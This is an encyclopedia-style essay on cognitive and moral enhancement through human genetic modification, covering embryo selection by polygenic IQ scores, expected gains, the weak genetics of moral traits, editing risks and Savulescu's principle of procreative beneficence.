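# Cognitive and Moral Enhancement as Aims of Human Genetic Modification

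## What genetic enhancement is and how traits are chosen

Genetic enhancement means selecting or altering genes to obtain or improve a capacity, whether or not any disease is involved. The capacity may be physical, such as height or resistance to infection, but most of the philosophical debate has been about the mind. *Cognitive enhancement* aims to improve intelligence, memory, attention or other thinking abilities. *Moral enhancement* aims to make people morally better, for example in their motives, dispositions or judgement. Philosophers have debated both since the 2000s, and parents can already buy a limited form of cognitive enhancement. A few American companies test embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF, in which doctors fertilise eggs outside the body) and estimate how intelligent each resulting child would be.

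Nucleus Genomics, a New York company, calculates that in a set of ten embryos, the one with the highest predicted IQ would on average stand 14.3 points above the one with the lowest, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. Picking the top embryo over an average one gains about half of that, 7.2 points. Both numbers come from a mathematical model, not from following children whose parents chose them this way. Parents will also see rankings for other traits, and the embryo that comes first for IQ may come fourth for heart disease. Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) describes Max Reilly of British Columbia, who went to the company Herasight mainly to lower a child's risk of Alzheimer's disease but also liked the thought of a child "a little bit sharper". Screening can cost as much as $50,000,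 not including IVF.

The traits that Michigan Public lists for these companies range from IQ and longevity to acne and left-handedness, and do not include kindness. If the clinic ranked the same embryos by predicted kindness, the laboratory work would hardly change, but the couple would have different things to consider. A clever child can expect to get some of the benefit of being clever, whereas a child's kindness largely benefits other people and may even leave the child worse off. The couple might also disagree about what kindness is, and better genetics could not settle that disagreement. A neighbour who doesn't mind parents wanting a bright child might feel differently about a clinic, or a government, that decides what counts as a good person.

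### What counts as an enhancement

Writers use the word "enhancement" in at least three senses, and whether an ordinary case counts as enhancement can depend on which sense is used. Suppose a safe intervention would give a child an IQ of 90 instead of 75. Test makers set the average at 100, and roughly one person in twenty scores below 75. Doctors usually start to consider a diagnosis of intellectual disability at about 70, and only if the person also has trouble with daily life. A child with an IQ of 75 would therefore usually not be diagnosed, even though a score that low matters a good deal.

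The most common sense of "enhancement" contrasts it with treatment. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) follows the bioethicist Eric Juengst's wording, in which an enhancement improves human form or functioning "beyond what is necessary to sustain or restore good health". Many people's reactions follow this distinction. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* observes that parents who use embryo testing to avoid a horrific disease attract little criticism, and contrasts them with parents who also want the child to be highly intelligent and slender.

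Applying the definition requires deciding where health ends, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) describes three ways to do so. One is to let the professions decide. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's ethics opinion *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) places selection for intelligence, height and eye colour outside the scope of reproductive medicine. This settles the case of 75 and 90 for now, at least for embryo selection, but only by convention, and doctors have a long record of treating new problems as medical when patients and society want them to.

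A less arbitrary approach defines treatment by normal function. On this view, health is being able to do what others of the same age and sex can do, and treatment brings patients back into the normal range and up to their own inborn level within it. If lead poisoning had lowered our child's score by fifteen points, restoring them would be treatment. If the child's genes had made a score of 75 likely from the start, adding the same fifteen points would look like an enhancement, unless the normal range is drawn so narrowly that 75 falls outside it. It is hard to see why the cause should matter so much when the person needs help reading a lease either way. The idea of an inborn level also gives no guidance for an embryo, because the parents propose to choose the genes that fix that level. Vaccination is hard to classify too, since it raises resistance to disease above normal but people generally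 regard it as medicine.

The remaining approach counts a change as treatment only if it addresses a diagnosable disease or disability. If a child with an IQ of 75 has no diagnosis, raising it to 90 is enhancement, while raising another child's IQ from 68 to 83 may well be treatment. This approach matches how doctors and insurers behave, but it also gives them a reason to invent diagnoses.

The philosopher David Resnik concluded that the distinction between treatment and enhancement deserves little weight. Anomaly and Johnson, in *The Ethics of Genetic Enhancement*, retell his example: if normal means healthy, then crooked teeth are healthy and Einstein's intelligence is a disease, so lowering it would be a treatment. Norman Daniels, who has written on justice in health care, replies that a blurred line can still be good enough for policy. A public health system with a limited budget has to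 set priorities, and serious disadvantages have a stronger claim than improvements to people who are already doing well. The line helps to decide who pays, which is a separate question from what is wrong. Daniels's reasoning would seem to favour raising an IQ from 75 to 90 over raising one from 120 to 135, whatever the two changes are called.

In a second sense, which makes no reference to health, to enhance is to improve a capacity, or create a new one, so that a person can do something better. Raising an IQ from 75 to 90 then counts as enhancement whether lead, an inherited syndrome or ordinary variation caused the low score. Spectacles and piano lessons also count. With so broad a definition, people can no longer tell from the word alone whether an enhancement is a cause for concern, though this could equally be an advantage because the word doesn't prejudge the matter.

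Anomaly and Johnson also allow for a third sense, in which an enhancement makes a person's life go better as a whole. Our case probably qualifies, since someone at 90 has more jobs open to them and is less likely to be harmed by misunderstanding a contract or medicine label. But the answer depends on the rest of the child's life and on side effects. If the same genetic change brought a high risk of severe depression, it would not be an enhancement. A move from 130 to 145 might not qualify even without side effects. This definition gives an odd result for kindness. If other people exploit generous children, making a child more generous could lower her expected well-being, and then it would not count as an enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a version of this worry about altruism that compromises survival skills.

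The capacity sense of enhancement is the most useful for comparing intelligence with moral traits, counting a disposition such as patience as a capacity, because it leaves open whether a change is good and for whom. When parents choose between embryos, they determine which possible child will exist rather than raising any child's IQ from, say, 75 to 90. The definition of genetic enhancement therefore has to cover selecting genes as well as altering them. Embryo selection also raises the non-identity problem, the puzzle of whether such a choice can benefit or harm the resulting child.

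### From many small effects to one score

Some conditions depend on a single gene. For example, people whose HBB genes carry a particular mutation develop sickle cell anaemia, and laboratories can test for that mutation directly. Intelligence is *polygenic*, meaning that a very large number of genetic variants each affect it slightly. Height is also polygenic. According to Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, one height-increasing variant adds between a tenth of a millimetre and a millimetre, or twice that if a person inherits a copy from each parent.

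Geneticists estimate these effects by comparing the DNA and measured traits of very large numbers of people, variant by variant. A *polygenic score* is a statistical forecast made by adding up the estimated effects of all the variants in one person's or embryo's DNA. Nucleus adds up the effects of about seven million variants. Calculating a score doesn't require knowing what any variant does in the body, and Porneso writes that this is unknown for almost all of them because they lie in stretches of DNA with no known function.

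*Heritability* is the share of the differences in a trait among people in a population that is associated with genetic differences among them. It describes the population, so a heritability of one half does not mean that half of any person's intelligence came from their genes. Heritable traits are also not necessarily fixed. Glasses, for example, correct inherited short sight. Heritability limits how well a polygenic score could ever predict a trait, but today's scores fall well short of that limit because researchers have not found or accurately measured many of the variants involved.

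Both quantities can change with circumstances. Porneso imagines geneticists estimating how variants affected educational achievement among sixteenth-century women and applying the estimates today. The resulting score would be zero, presumably because hardly any of those women had the chance of an education. Less drastic versions of the problem are common. Most studies have used people of European ancestry, and scores built from those studies give noisier predictions for people of African, Asian or mixed ancestry.

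A couple's embryos are siblings, and genetic scores are worse at telling siblings apart than strangers, partly because siblings are more alike. Siblings share about half of the genetic material that varies between people, so a score has smaller differences to detect, while accidents of development and experience still create as much difference between siblings as between strangers.

The other part of the reason is that strangers differ in much besides their genes, and a score can pick up some of those other differences by mistake. If a variant happens to be common in families who own a lot of books, a study of unrelated people will find that carriers do better at school, and the score will give the variant a small positive weight even though the books caused the difference. Similarly, a variant that makes parents more patient teachers can help a child who never inherited it. These connections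 make the score look more accurate among strangers. That added accuracy disappears when two sisters from the same house are compared, since both had the same books and parents. Chance alone decided which sister got the variant, so any difference still associated with it is much more likely to be a real genetic effect.

A company that wants to rank embryos should therefore report *within-family prediction*, meaning how well its score predicts differences between siblings. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings from a British research database, all of European ancestry. The companies and the medical societies still disagree about how well current scores predict intelligence or anything like a moral trait.

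### Selecting and editing

Embryo selection means choosing among existing embryos without changing their DNA. Technicians take a few cells from each embryo, copy the DNA many times and read its sequence, usually with the help of blood or saliva from the parents. Software then calculates the scores, and the parents choose which embryo to transfer to the womb. Selection cannot supply a variant that neither parent carries (new mutations aside) or combine the best parts of different embryos. The number of embryos matters a great deal, though with diminishing returns. By Nucleus's own figures, the expected gap between the top and bottom embryos is 10.8 IQ points with five embryos, and another five add only 3.5. Porneso thinks ranking is hardly worthwhile with fewer than five embryos and better suited to couples who can produce ten or more. Many couples cannot produce that many, and the American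 Society for Reproductive Medicine warns that some patients end up with only one embryo fit to transfer and that the highest-ranked embryo may fail to implant.

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that the resulting person carries the change and can pass it on. The usual tool is CRISPR, a system adapted from bacteria that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In principle, editing avoids the main limit of embryo selection because it can introduce a variant that neither parent has. It suits conditions with one well-understood cause much better than it suits intelligence. To change intelligence much, an editor would have to make hundreds or thousands of changes, each with some risk of error, and would have to know which variants cause the differences in intelligence. Selecting embryos by polygenic score doesn't require that knowledge. Many of the variants in the score are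 only markers that sit close to the real cause on the chromosome. An embryo generally inherits the two together, so selecting for the marker also selects for the cause, whereas editing the marker alone might have no effect.

Both methods are complicated by *pleiotropy*, in which one genetic variant affects several traits. Parents who select for one trait may unknowingly get more or less of another. This side effect can be beneficial. Anomaly and Johnson mention a genetic change that protects against HIV and may also improve memory. But if researchers have not studied the second trait, nobody can tell the parents whether it will increase or decrease.

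Editing the genes of an adult, or of a child already born, is a different enterprise. Doctors already treat sickle cell disease by removing blood-forming cells, editing them and returning them to the patient. Such a change normally stays with that patient and does not reach their descendants, and an adult can agree to it or refuse. It works best where doctors can get at the relevant cells. The brain is a hard organ to reach, and by adulthood the genes that guided its growth have done most of that part of their job. Anomaly and Johnson make the general point that many enhancements would involve whole systems of the body and so would have to happen in the embryo. That is why the argument about genes and the mind is mostly an argument about what parents may do. (Soufi, in *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, interviewed Anomaly about Herasight's tests ahead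 of a 2026 industry conference, and it is fair to bear that connection in mind when reading the chapter's generally friendly view of enhancement.)

### How the two debates began

In 2001, the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu gave the argument about choosing intelligence its present form by proposing the principle of procreative beneficence. It holds that couples should select, of the children they could have, the one they can expect to have the best life, given the available information. Savulescu explicitly applied the principle to genes unrelated to disease, with intelligence as a leading example. Earlier writers had mostly asked whether parents may choose such traits, but Savulescu argued that parents have a moral reason to do so, based mainly on how well the child's own life would go.

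Several lines of argument introduced moral enhancement in 2008. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, offered it as a counterexample to the view that using biomedical technology to enhance people is always wrong. Critics often objected that enhancement helps the enhanced person and harms everyone else, as when someone made more intelligent beats others to a job. Douglas replied that this objection has little force against an alteration that can reasonably be expected to leave someone with morally better motives overall, since better motives tend to benefit other people. The examples were modest: weakening a strong aversion to certain racial groups or an impulse to violent aggression. Douglas imagined an adult who freely takes something like a pill, and the argument did not involve embryos. Douglas cited evidence of a genetic contribution to aggression only to show that such drives have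 a biological basis that medicine might learn to influence.

In 2008, Halley Faust extended the discussion to moral traits with a thought experiment about an imaginary set of gene variants that predisposes its carriers to behave better than average. Faust asked whether selecting embryos with these variants would be permissible, or even obligatory. The same year, Ingmar Persson and Savulescu argued that making people cleverer speeds up science, which gives ever smaller groups the means to do enormous harm, and that moral enhancement has therefore become urgent. In 2009, Mark Walker proposed a Genetic Virtue Project, which would look for the genetic basis of traits such as honesty and then use it to make virtue more common. His main defence was that parents and schools already try to shape children's characters, so an objection that would count equally against moral education cannot be decisive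 against genetic methods. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, defended their argument against the philosopher John Harris and stated that the means of moral enhancement should include genetic ones.

The literature then grew quickly. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 articles and sorted their arguments into six clusters. One cluster was about whether people could ever agree on what moral enhancement should involve.

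## How far genes can be used to choose intelligence or moral traits

When Savulescu proposed procreative beneficence in 2001, nobody could have ranked embryos by intelligence. Companies now do it, and published data allow a rough estimate of the benefit. The best guess is a gain of about seven IQ points when parents choose from ten embryos, and less than three when they choose from two. Prediction of moral traits is much less advanced. Twin studies suggest that genes matter for altruism and antisocial behaviour, but researchers have struggled to use this to make useful predictions, and it is doubtful that the traits they predict amount to morality.

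### The evidence for an intelligence score

The most detailed public evidence comes from Herasight, which sells a polygenic score for general cognitive ability called CogPGT. Its researchers posted a preprint, *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, in October 2025, and a journal published a revised version in 2026. Herasight paid for the research, and all the authors are employees who hold shares in the company.

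The team worked mainly with UK Biobank, a research database with DNA and health records from about half a million British volunteers. Many had taken a reasoning test of 13 verbal and numerical questions. The researchers estimated how each genetic variant related to test results in about 182,000 people, then refined the estimates with data from studies of related traits. They kept siblings out of this stage so they could test the finished genetic score on them.

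Among unrelated people, the CogPGT score explained 16.4% of the differences in test results, while earlier published scores had explained no more than 10%. The more important test compared 4,642 pairs of siblings. On average, a sibling who scored one standard deviation higher on CogPGT did 0.355 standard deviations better on the reasoning test. (A standard deviation measures how spread out a trait is, and for IQ it is 15 points.) Without the sibling comparison, the figure was 0.406, so nearly nine-tenths of the association remained when siblings were compared. A second test, on 736 pairs of American siblings aged nine or ten, gave 0.363.

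The researchers then corrected for measurement error. Thirteen questions measure intelligence roughly, and people who sit the test twice get somewhat different results. The correlation between the two sittings is 0.607. Random error of this kind hides part of any real association, and the standard remedy is to divide by the square root of that correlation:

0.355 ÷ √0.607 = 0.456

After a similar correction for the American children, the two samples together gave 0.448. The correction makes sense for parents, who care about a child's ability and not about one short quiz. It assumes that the quiz measures the same ability as a full IQ test and that the errors are unrelated to genes. Two other statistical methods gave similar answers. Anyone who distrusts the correction can use 0.355 instead, which lowers every estimate of the benefit by about a fifth.

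Like most polygenic scores, CogPGT is less accurate for people without European ancestry. In the American sample, it kept 66% of its effect among African Americans, 89% among Hispanic Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans, though the last figure came from only 136 children.

The siblings' later lives also differed a little. The higher-scoring sibling tended to have more education, a higher-status job and a higher family income. The researchers detected no difference in general happiness or job satisfaction, although they may have had too few siblings to pick up a small one. That matters for an argument like Savulescu's, which is about how well the child's life goes.

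The figures come from Herasight, a company that profits from them, which is a reason for caution. The sibling design is good, and the researchers describe it well enough for others to repeat it. But when the journal's reviewers asked for the full recipe for the score, Herasight refused, citing trade secrecy. One reviewer strongly recommended rejecting the paper unless the company provided the recipe. The editor published the paper anyway and noted that outsiders could not verify the predictive figures independently. The researchers also built a weaker score from largely public data, and it also held up among siblings. This supports the general finding but doesn't confirm exactly how well Herasight's own score predicts.

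### What geneticists object to

One objection is that common genetic variants may explain too little of the difference in IQ between siblings for embryo selection to achieve much. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, which the statistical geneticist Sasha Gusev wrote for The Infinitesimal before CogPGT appeared, draws on a large sibling study in which these variants accounted for 14% of the differences in IQ within families. Gusev treats this as a ceiling and calculates that even a perfect score of this type would give parents choosing among ten embryos a gain of about six points. For comparison, when one person takes an IQ test twice in a month, the two results differ by eight points on average.

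Herasight's corrected association of 0.45 means that its score explains about 20% of the differences (the square of 0.45), which seems to exceed Gusev's ceiling of 14%. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because Gusev's figure also comes from imperfect tests but isn't corrected for their error. If those tests were about as unreliable as the one in UK Biobank, the correction would raise the ceiling to about 23%. Without the correction, Herasight's score explains just under 13%, which would mean that it already captures most of what common variants can explain.

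Gusev also worries about an odd pattern in how variants relate to intelligence. A variant can affect a child's intelligence directly, if the child inherits it, or be linked to it through the parents, for example through the home they provide. In UK Biobank, these two associations were negatively correlated (−0.588), though one would expect them to point the same way. Other studies have found the same pattern for depression and several other traits. Nobody has a convincing explanation. Gusev suspects hidden biases in the data, which could also distort the scores. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, but the pattern is still a reason to be uneasy about selling predictions based on these associations.

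Porneso's warning that genetic effects can change with circumstances applies here too, because the people who supply the data are about two generations older than the children whose traits companies predict. Herasight found no sign that its score worked differently in richer or poorer American homes. That finding is mildly reassuring, but it can't show how well the score will work for a child who takes an exam in the 2040s.

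### How many IQ points parents can expect

The expected gain from choosing the top-scoring embryo is the product of four numbers:

Expected gain = (expected maximum of *n* draws) × 0.71 × (within-family association) × 15

The first number depends on how many embryos the couple has. The embryos' scores follow a bell curve around the couple's average, and the more embryos there are, the further above that average the best one is likely to be. The best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above it, and the best of ten is 1.54 above.

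The 0.71 accounts for the genetic similarity between siblings. Gusev explains that the genetic variance among siblings is half the variance in the whole population. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, the standard deviation among siblings is the square root of one half, or about 0.71, times the population's. The within-family association then converts a difference in score into a difference in ability, and multiplying by 15 turns that into IQ points.

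Using Herasight's corrected figure, the highest-scoring of ten embryos has an expected advantage of 1.54 × 0.71 × 0.45 × 15, or about 7 points, over one picked at random. The bell curve is symmetrical, so the lowest-scoring embryo falls about as far below the average, and the expected gap between the two is about 15 points.

| Viable embryos | Expected maximum (standard deviations) | Gain over a random embryo, corrected (0.448) | Gain over a random embryo, uncorrected (0.355) | Gap between highest and lowest, corrected |
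|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 14.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 8.9 | 7.0 | 17.7 |

The first few embryos add the most. Going from one embryo to five gains 5.5 IQ points, while going from ten to twenty gains only 1.6. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reported that Herasight promised six to nine extra points when it launched its IQ predictor. By this formula, a couple would need about six embryos to gain six points and about twenty to gain nine.

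A couple with ten embryos may not get the full gain from selection, because the top-ranked embryo may not implant. The average gain is about 7.3 points for the top-ranked embryo and about 4.8 for the second. If each transfer had an even chance of producing a child and the couple worked down the list until one succeeded, the average gain would be about 5.3 points. For an African American couple it would be perhaps 3.5, if the score's loss of accuracy for African Americans is as large among siblings as among unrelated people.

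Better scores will increase the gain from choosing among embryos, but only up to a point. Sequencing a whole genome picks up rare variants that older methods missed. A whole-genome study of 34 traits and diseases found that genetic factors explained 30% of the differences between people on average, and 74% for height (University of Queensland, 2025). Similar analyses suggest 33% to 40% for cognitive ability. If a score captured the full 40%, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain about ten IQ points. Parents would need far more embryos, or some way to edit them, to gain much more.

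All of these numbers are averages. Upbringing, chance and genetic effects that the score misses still produce most of the differences between siblings, so many parents who pick the top-scoring embryo would get a child less intelligent than one they passed over would have been. The formula for the gains is fairly well supported. The researchers who first calculated them, in 2019, tested their theory against real families with many children and found that it held.

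### What Nucleus's 14.3 points measure

In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics published its calculation of a 14.3-point IQ difference among ten embryos. The formula gives nearly the same result. According to Radar Digital, Nucleus's model explained about 19% of the cognitive differences among family members. The square root of 0.19 is about 0.44, and putting that into the formula gives a gain of 7.1 points and a gap of 14.2. For five embryos the gap is 10.8, which matches the company's figure exactly.

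The company's arithmetic is fine if the 19% is right, but parents would gain 14.3 points only if they would otherwise have picked the worst embryo. *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* (Komando, 2026) mentions an outside analysis that put the gain over an average embryo closer to five points, which would imply a within-family association of about 0.3. Nucleus charges about $6,000 on top of the cost of IVF, so only some families can buy this possible advantage, as D'Agostino (2026) points out in *Optimized Offspring*.

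On 11 September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus Genomics change or drop some of the claims in its advertisements. It concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest IQ as an adult. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) lists disease risk, height and eye colour among the other predictions whose accuracy the advertisements overstated. Nucleus disagreed and said it would appeal.

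Choosing embryos by score can raise average IQ without reliably identifying the embryo that would have the highest IQ. Suppose all ten embryos became adults and took an IQ test. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, as studies usually find, a rough calculation suggests that the top-ranked embryo would score highest only about one time in four. Those odds are better than the one in ten from choosing at random, but well short of what Nucleus implied with its advertising slogan, "Have your best baby".

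In 2025, Herasight also called Nucleus's predictions misleading and unreliable. The two companies compete for the same customers, and Nucleus has since released its current models.

Professional societies have been more sceptical. In 2024 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics concluded that embryo screening with polygenic scores had no proven clinical usefulness and that the practice had "moved too fast with too little evidence". Its president, Susan Klugman, said that new tests need more research when they enter clinical practice (Medical Xpress, 2024). In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine said the technology was not ready for clinical practice and advised against offering it to patients for now (ASRM, 2025).

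Both societies were judging tests for disease risk. The American college did not consider broader ethical and social questions, and the American Society for Reproductive Medicine declined to discuss nonmedical traits in its ethics opinion. Their verdicts are therefore little evidence about whether seven points is a good estimate, but they are relevant to whether a doctor should offer the test. Doctors normally want evidence from actual patients, and nobody has followed children chosen this way into adulthood.

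### Genes for altruism and antisocial behaviour

Research on the genetics of moral traits began with twins. Identical twins share nearly all their DNA, while fraternal twins share about half of the DNA that varies between people, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait, genes are a likely reason. In 1986 J. Philippe Rushton, a psychologist whose later work on race has been widely condemned by other scientists, gave questionnaires on altruism, empathy and aggression to 573 pairs of adult twins in Britain. Genes seemed to explain about half of the differences in each trait. In 2002 Soo Hyun Rhee and Irwin Waldman combined 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behaviour and estimated that genes explained 41% of the differences. Estimates are lower when researchers observe what people do with money. A Swedish team led by David Cesarini asked twins to divide a sum between themselves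 and a charity, and found that genes explained only about a fifth of the differences in giving.

Researchers cannot use these numbers to predict how kind an embryo will be, because a twin study estimates the total influence of genes without identifying a single variant. To build a predictive score, they need genome-wide studies, which compare people variant by variant, and for moral traits those have found little so far. In 2022 the Broad Antisocial Behavior Consortium pooled 28 samples with 85,359 people and found the first convincing association, in the gene FOXP2. All the common variants together accounted for about 8% of the differences in antisocial behaviour, far below the 41% estimated from twins and adoptees. Gusev cites an average of 6% for children's behavioural traits in general.

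In 2021 a team led by Richard Karlsson Linnér published a much larger study, though one less directly about morality. The team combined data on about 1.5 million people to study externalising, psychologists' term for a tendency towards impulsive and rule-breaking behaviour. The resulting genetic score explained about 10% of the differences in externalising among unrelated people and also predicted criminal convictions to some extent.

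Putting the 8% from the antisocial behaviour study into the formula shows what parents might gain. The square root of 0.08 is about 0.28. There is no equivalent of IQ points for antisocial behaviour, so the answer has to stay in standard deviations:

1.54 × 0.71 × 0.28 ≈ 0.31

Choosing the best of ten embryos would therefore make the child less antisocial by about 0.3 standard deviations. The gain is 0.27 standard deviations with Gusev's 6% and 0.35 with the 10% for externalising. A child who would otherwise have been average would be better behaved than about 62% of the population. The equivalent figure for intelligence is 69%.

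This estimate is surprisingly close to the one for intelligence, but less solid. Herasight's figure comes from comparing siblings using an existing score. The 8% is the most that a score built from common variants could explain, and existing scores for antisocial behaviour explain less. It also comes from unrelated people, and the apparent genetic signal for behavioural traits often shrinks considerably when researchers compare siblings. With three embryos, even a score that reached the 8% limit would give a gain of only 0.17 standard deviations.

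A company could make the result sound far more impressive by counting convictions. Suppose the tendency to offend varies smoothly across the population, and the 10% of people with the strongest tendency are convicted at some point. Lowering a child's tendency by 0.31 standard deviations would then cut the risk of conviction from 10% to a little under 6%, which the company could truthfully advertise as a 40% reduction. Gusev makes the same complaint about obesity. Choosing an embryo may bring an adult's body mass index from 41 to 40, and if doctors draw the line for severe obesity at 40, this counts as preventing a case even though the person's health has hardly changed. Most of the children who "avoided" a conviction would likewise be only slightly better behaved.

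### Why the measures are poor stand-ins for morality

Even an accurate genetic score for convictions would only predict who gets caught and convicted, which depends on where the police patrol, who can afford a good lawyer and what the law forbids. British courts convicted men for consensual sex with other men until well into the twentieth century, and they imprisoned conscientious objectors during both world wars. A score trained on those courts' records would have classed these men as morally defective. A cruel employer or a clever fraudster, meanwhile, may have no criminal record.

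Criminal convictions also correlate with education. In 2018 a team led by Jasmin Wertz found that people with lower polygenic scores for years of schooling were somewhat more likely to have a criminal record. Parents who selected against convictions might therefore be selecting partly for slightly better performance at school rather than for honesty.

Questionnaires have different faults. Rushton's altruism scale asked people how often they had done things like giving money to charity or donating blood. Someone with money to spare and good health will score higher than an equally generous person who has neither. People also like to exaggerate their good deeds, and dishonest people have fewer scruples about doing so. The charity experiment avoids such exaggeration by using real money, but it records only one small decision, made on one day in front of researchers.

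The externalising score is based on the oddest measures. Karlsson Linnér's team combined seven traits, including attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), smoking, cannabis use, age at first sex and number of sexual partners. This is a sensible way to study self-control and addiction, as the team intended, but it would be a poor measure of virtue because it counts smoking and sexual history but not kindness or bullying.

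Being good also takes more than not being antisocial. A timid person may never hit anyone but never help anyone either. The largest genetic studies are about bad behaviour because courts, schools and doctors keep records of it, while nobody keeps comparable records of kindness. The nearest equivalent is a 2018 study in which about 47,000 customers of the testing company 23andMe filled in an empathy questionnaire. Common genetic variants accounted for about 11% of the differences in their scores, but the questionnaire measured only how empathetic people believed they were.

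Intelligence tests are imperfect too, but they are better supported than measures of morality. People who do well on one type of mental test tend to do well on others, and the results predict outcomes that researchers can check independently, such as education and occupation. Researchers have no agreed outcome against which to check measures of morality. Larger samples would make genetic scores better at predicting questionnaire answers and criminal convictions, but they would not make either a better measure of goodness.

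### Side effects on other traits

Pleiotropy, in which one genetic variant affects several traits, is still poorly understood. According to an EU-funded research project described in the CORDIS database, researchers have linked hundreds of thousands of variants to human traits but don't know how many traits each one affects.

The evidence so far on the side effects of selecting for intelligence is fairly reassuring. Earlier studies had linked variants for higher cognitive ability to autism and anorexia, so Herasight's team checked its genetic score for intelligence against 20 psychological traits in American children. Children with higher scores tended to have fewer ADHD symptoms, psychotic-like experiences and behavioural problems, and there was no sign that they had more autistic traits. The team also looked at 19 diseases among British siblings. Most of the associations were favourable,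 but only the one with high blood pressure passed a strict statistical test. The psychological results are somewhat uncertain because the team compared unrelated children, and some of the apparent benefit could come from growing up in a better-off home.

In the 23andMe study, the genetic variants associated with more empathy were also modestly associated with a higher risk of schizophrenia and anorexia. Some of this association may come from how people answer questionnaires. If the link is real, parents who chose the embryo with the highest predicted empathy would accept a slightly higher risk of serious illness for their child, mostly for the benefit of other people.

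Choosing embryos for intelligence might also slightly reduce antisocial behaviour. The 2022 consortium found a genetic correlation of −0.40 between the two traits, so variants associated with higher intelligence tend to be associated with less antisocial behaviour. Going by Herasight's figures, picking the embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of ten would reduce aggressive and rule-breaking behaviour by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect would probably be smaller after allowing for family background.

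Parents who want to select for both higher intelligence and less antisocial behaviour have to compromise, because the embryo that scores best on one will usually not score best on the other. If the two scores were unrelated and the parents gave them equal weight, the gain on each would shrink by about 30%. With ten embryos, they would get about five IQ points and a fifth of a standard deviation less antisocial behaviour. Selecting for more traits would shrink each gain further.

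### Editing many variants at once

Editing could in principle avoid these limits. In January 2025 the geneticist Peter Visscher and colleagues, including Savulescu, published the best-known estimate of its potential effects in *Nature*. They modelled the effect of editing about ten variants for each of several common diseases, including coronary artery disease, Alzheimer's disease, diabetes, schizophrenia and depression. Some of the modelled reductions in risk were very large. They expected that editing many variants in embryos might become feasible within about three decades, and acknowledged that their calculations were speculative.

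A few edits can do so much in the model partly because some diseases have variants with unusually strong effects, and partly because a person either has a disease or doesn't, so lowering the underlying risk can keep many people below the point where they fall ill. Intelligence has no such threshold, and each common variant affects it very little. Suppose for illustration that each successful edit added a tenth of an IQ point. An editor would need about 70 edits to match what parents could gain by choosing among ten embryos, and 300 to add 30 points. If each edit carried a 1% risk of serious damage, an embryo would have about a 50% chance of escaping serious damage with 70 edits and about a 5% chance with 300.

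In the same journal, the geneticists Shai Carmi and Kevin Mitchell and the law professor Henry Greely responded that editing embryos to prevent disease was unsafe and unproven. They argued in part that geneticists mostly don't know which variants cause disease, so an editor might change one that is only a marker, taking a risk with no benefit. Effects estimated one at a time also may not add up when dozens of variants are changed together, particularly if no living person has the resulting combination.

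Experiments have shown that editing embryos can damage their chromosomes. In 2020 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University used CRISPR on human embryos to cut a gene linked to blindness. About half of the cuts went unrepaired, and many of the embryos lost a large part of a chromosome or all of it. Newer tools avoid much of this damage because they can rewrite a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands, but researchers still need to know which letter to change.

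Pleiotropy, in which one variant affects several traits, is a bigger worry with editing than with embryo selection. Parents who choose among their own embryos get a combination of variants much like those that already occur in the family. Editing could push one trait far outside the normal range and change other traits too. Visscher and colleagues noted that a variant can lower the risk of one disease while raising the risk of another. The problem hardly arises yet for moral traits, because there are so few known genes to edit. The largest study of antisocial behaviour found one clearly associated gene, and its effect on any one person's conduct is tiny.

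## The case for choosing intelligence

Parents who can choose from ten embryos may gain about seven IQ points, but that fact alone doesn't give them a reason to choose. Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence is the best-known attempt to supply one. Savulescu wrote it for embryo selection, but as Sparrow observes in *Human germline genome editing* (2021), it is clearly meant to cover editing too. Applied to intelligence, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

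1. Of the children a couple could have, some are likely to have better lives than others.
2. Other things being equal, a more intelligent child is likely to have a better life.
3. Parents have a moral reason to choose the possible child with the best expected life.
4. So, other things being equal, parents have a moral reason to choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence.

Hardly anyone disputes that some possible children would have better lives than others. During the 2015–2016 Zika epidemic, Public Health England advised people returning from affected countries to wait three months before conceiving, because the virus can damage a fetus's brain. In *Reasons and Reproduction*, McMahan and Savulescu (2023) point out that following this advice meant having a different child, since a different egg and sperm would join. The advice makes sense only if the later child could expect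 a better life.

In *Genetic Interventions and the Ethics of Enhancement of Human Beings*, Savulescu argues that health matters only as a means. On his view, disease is bad because it hurts people, frustrates their wishes and keeps them from worthwhile activities. Anything else with those effects, including an ordinary trait, should matter for the same reason.

### Whether intelligence makes a life go better

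Savulescu counts intelligence among the "all-purpose goods", traits that help people whatever kind of life they choose. Others include memory, patience, empathy and a sense of humour. This is plausible for intelligence, since farmers, nuns and nurses all have to plan ahead and follow their doctor's instructions. But Anomaly (2024) notes in *Creating Future People* that people are ambivalent about intelligence. Most would like to be cleverer, yet many also think of high intelligence as a curse because it makes people see faults in the world that they cannot fix.

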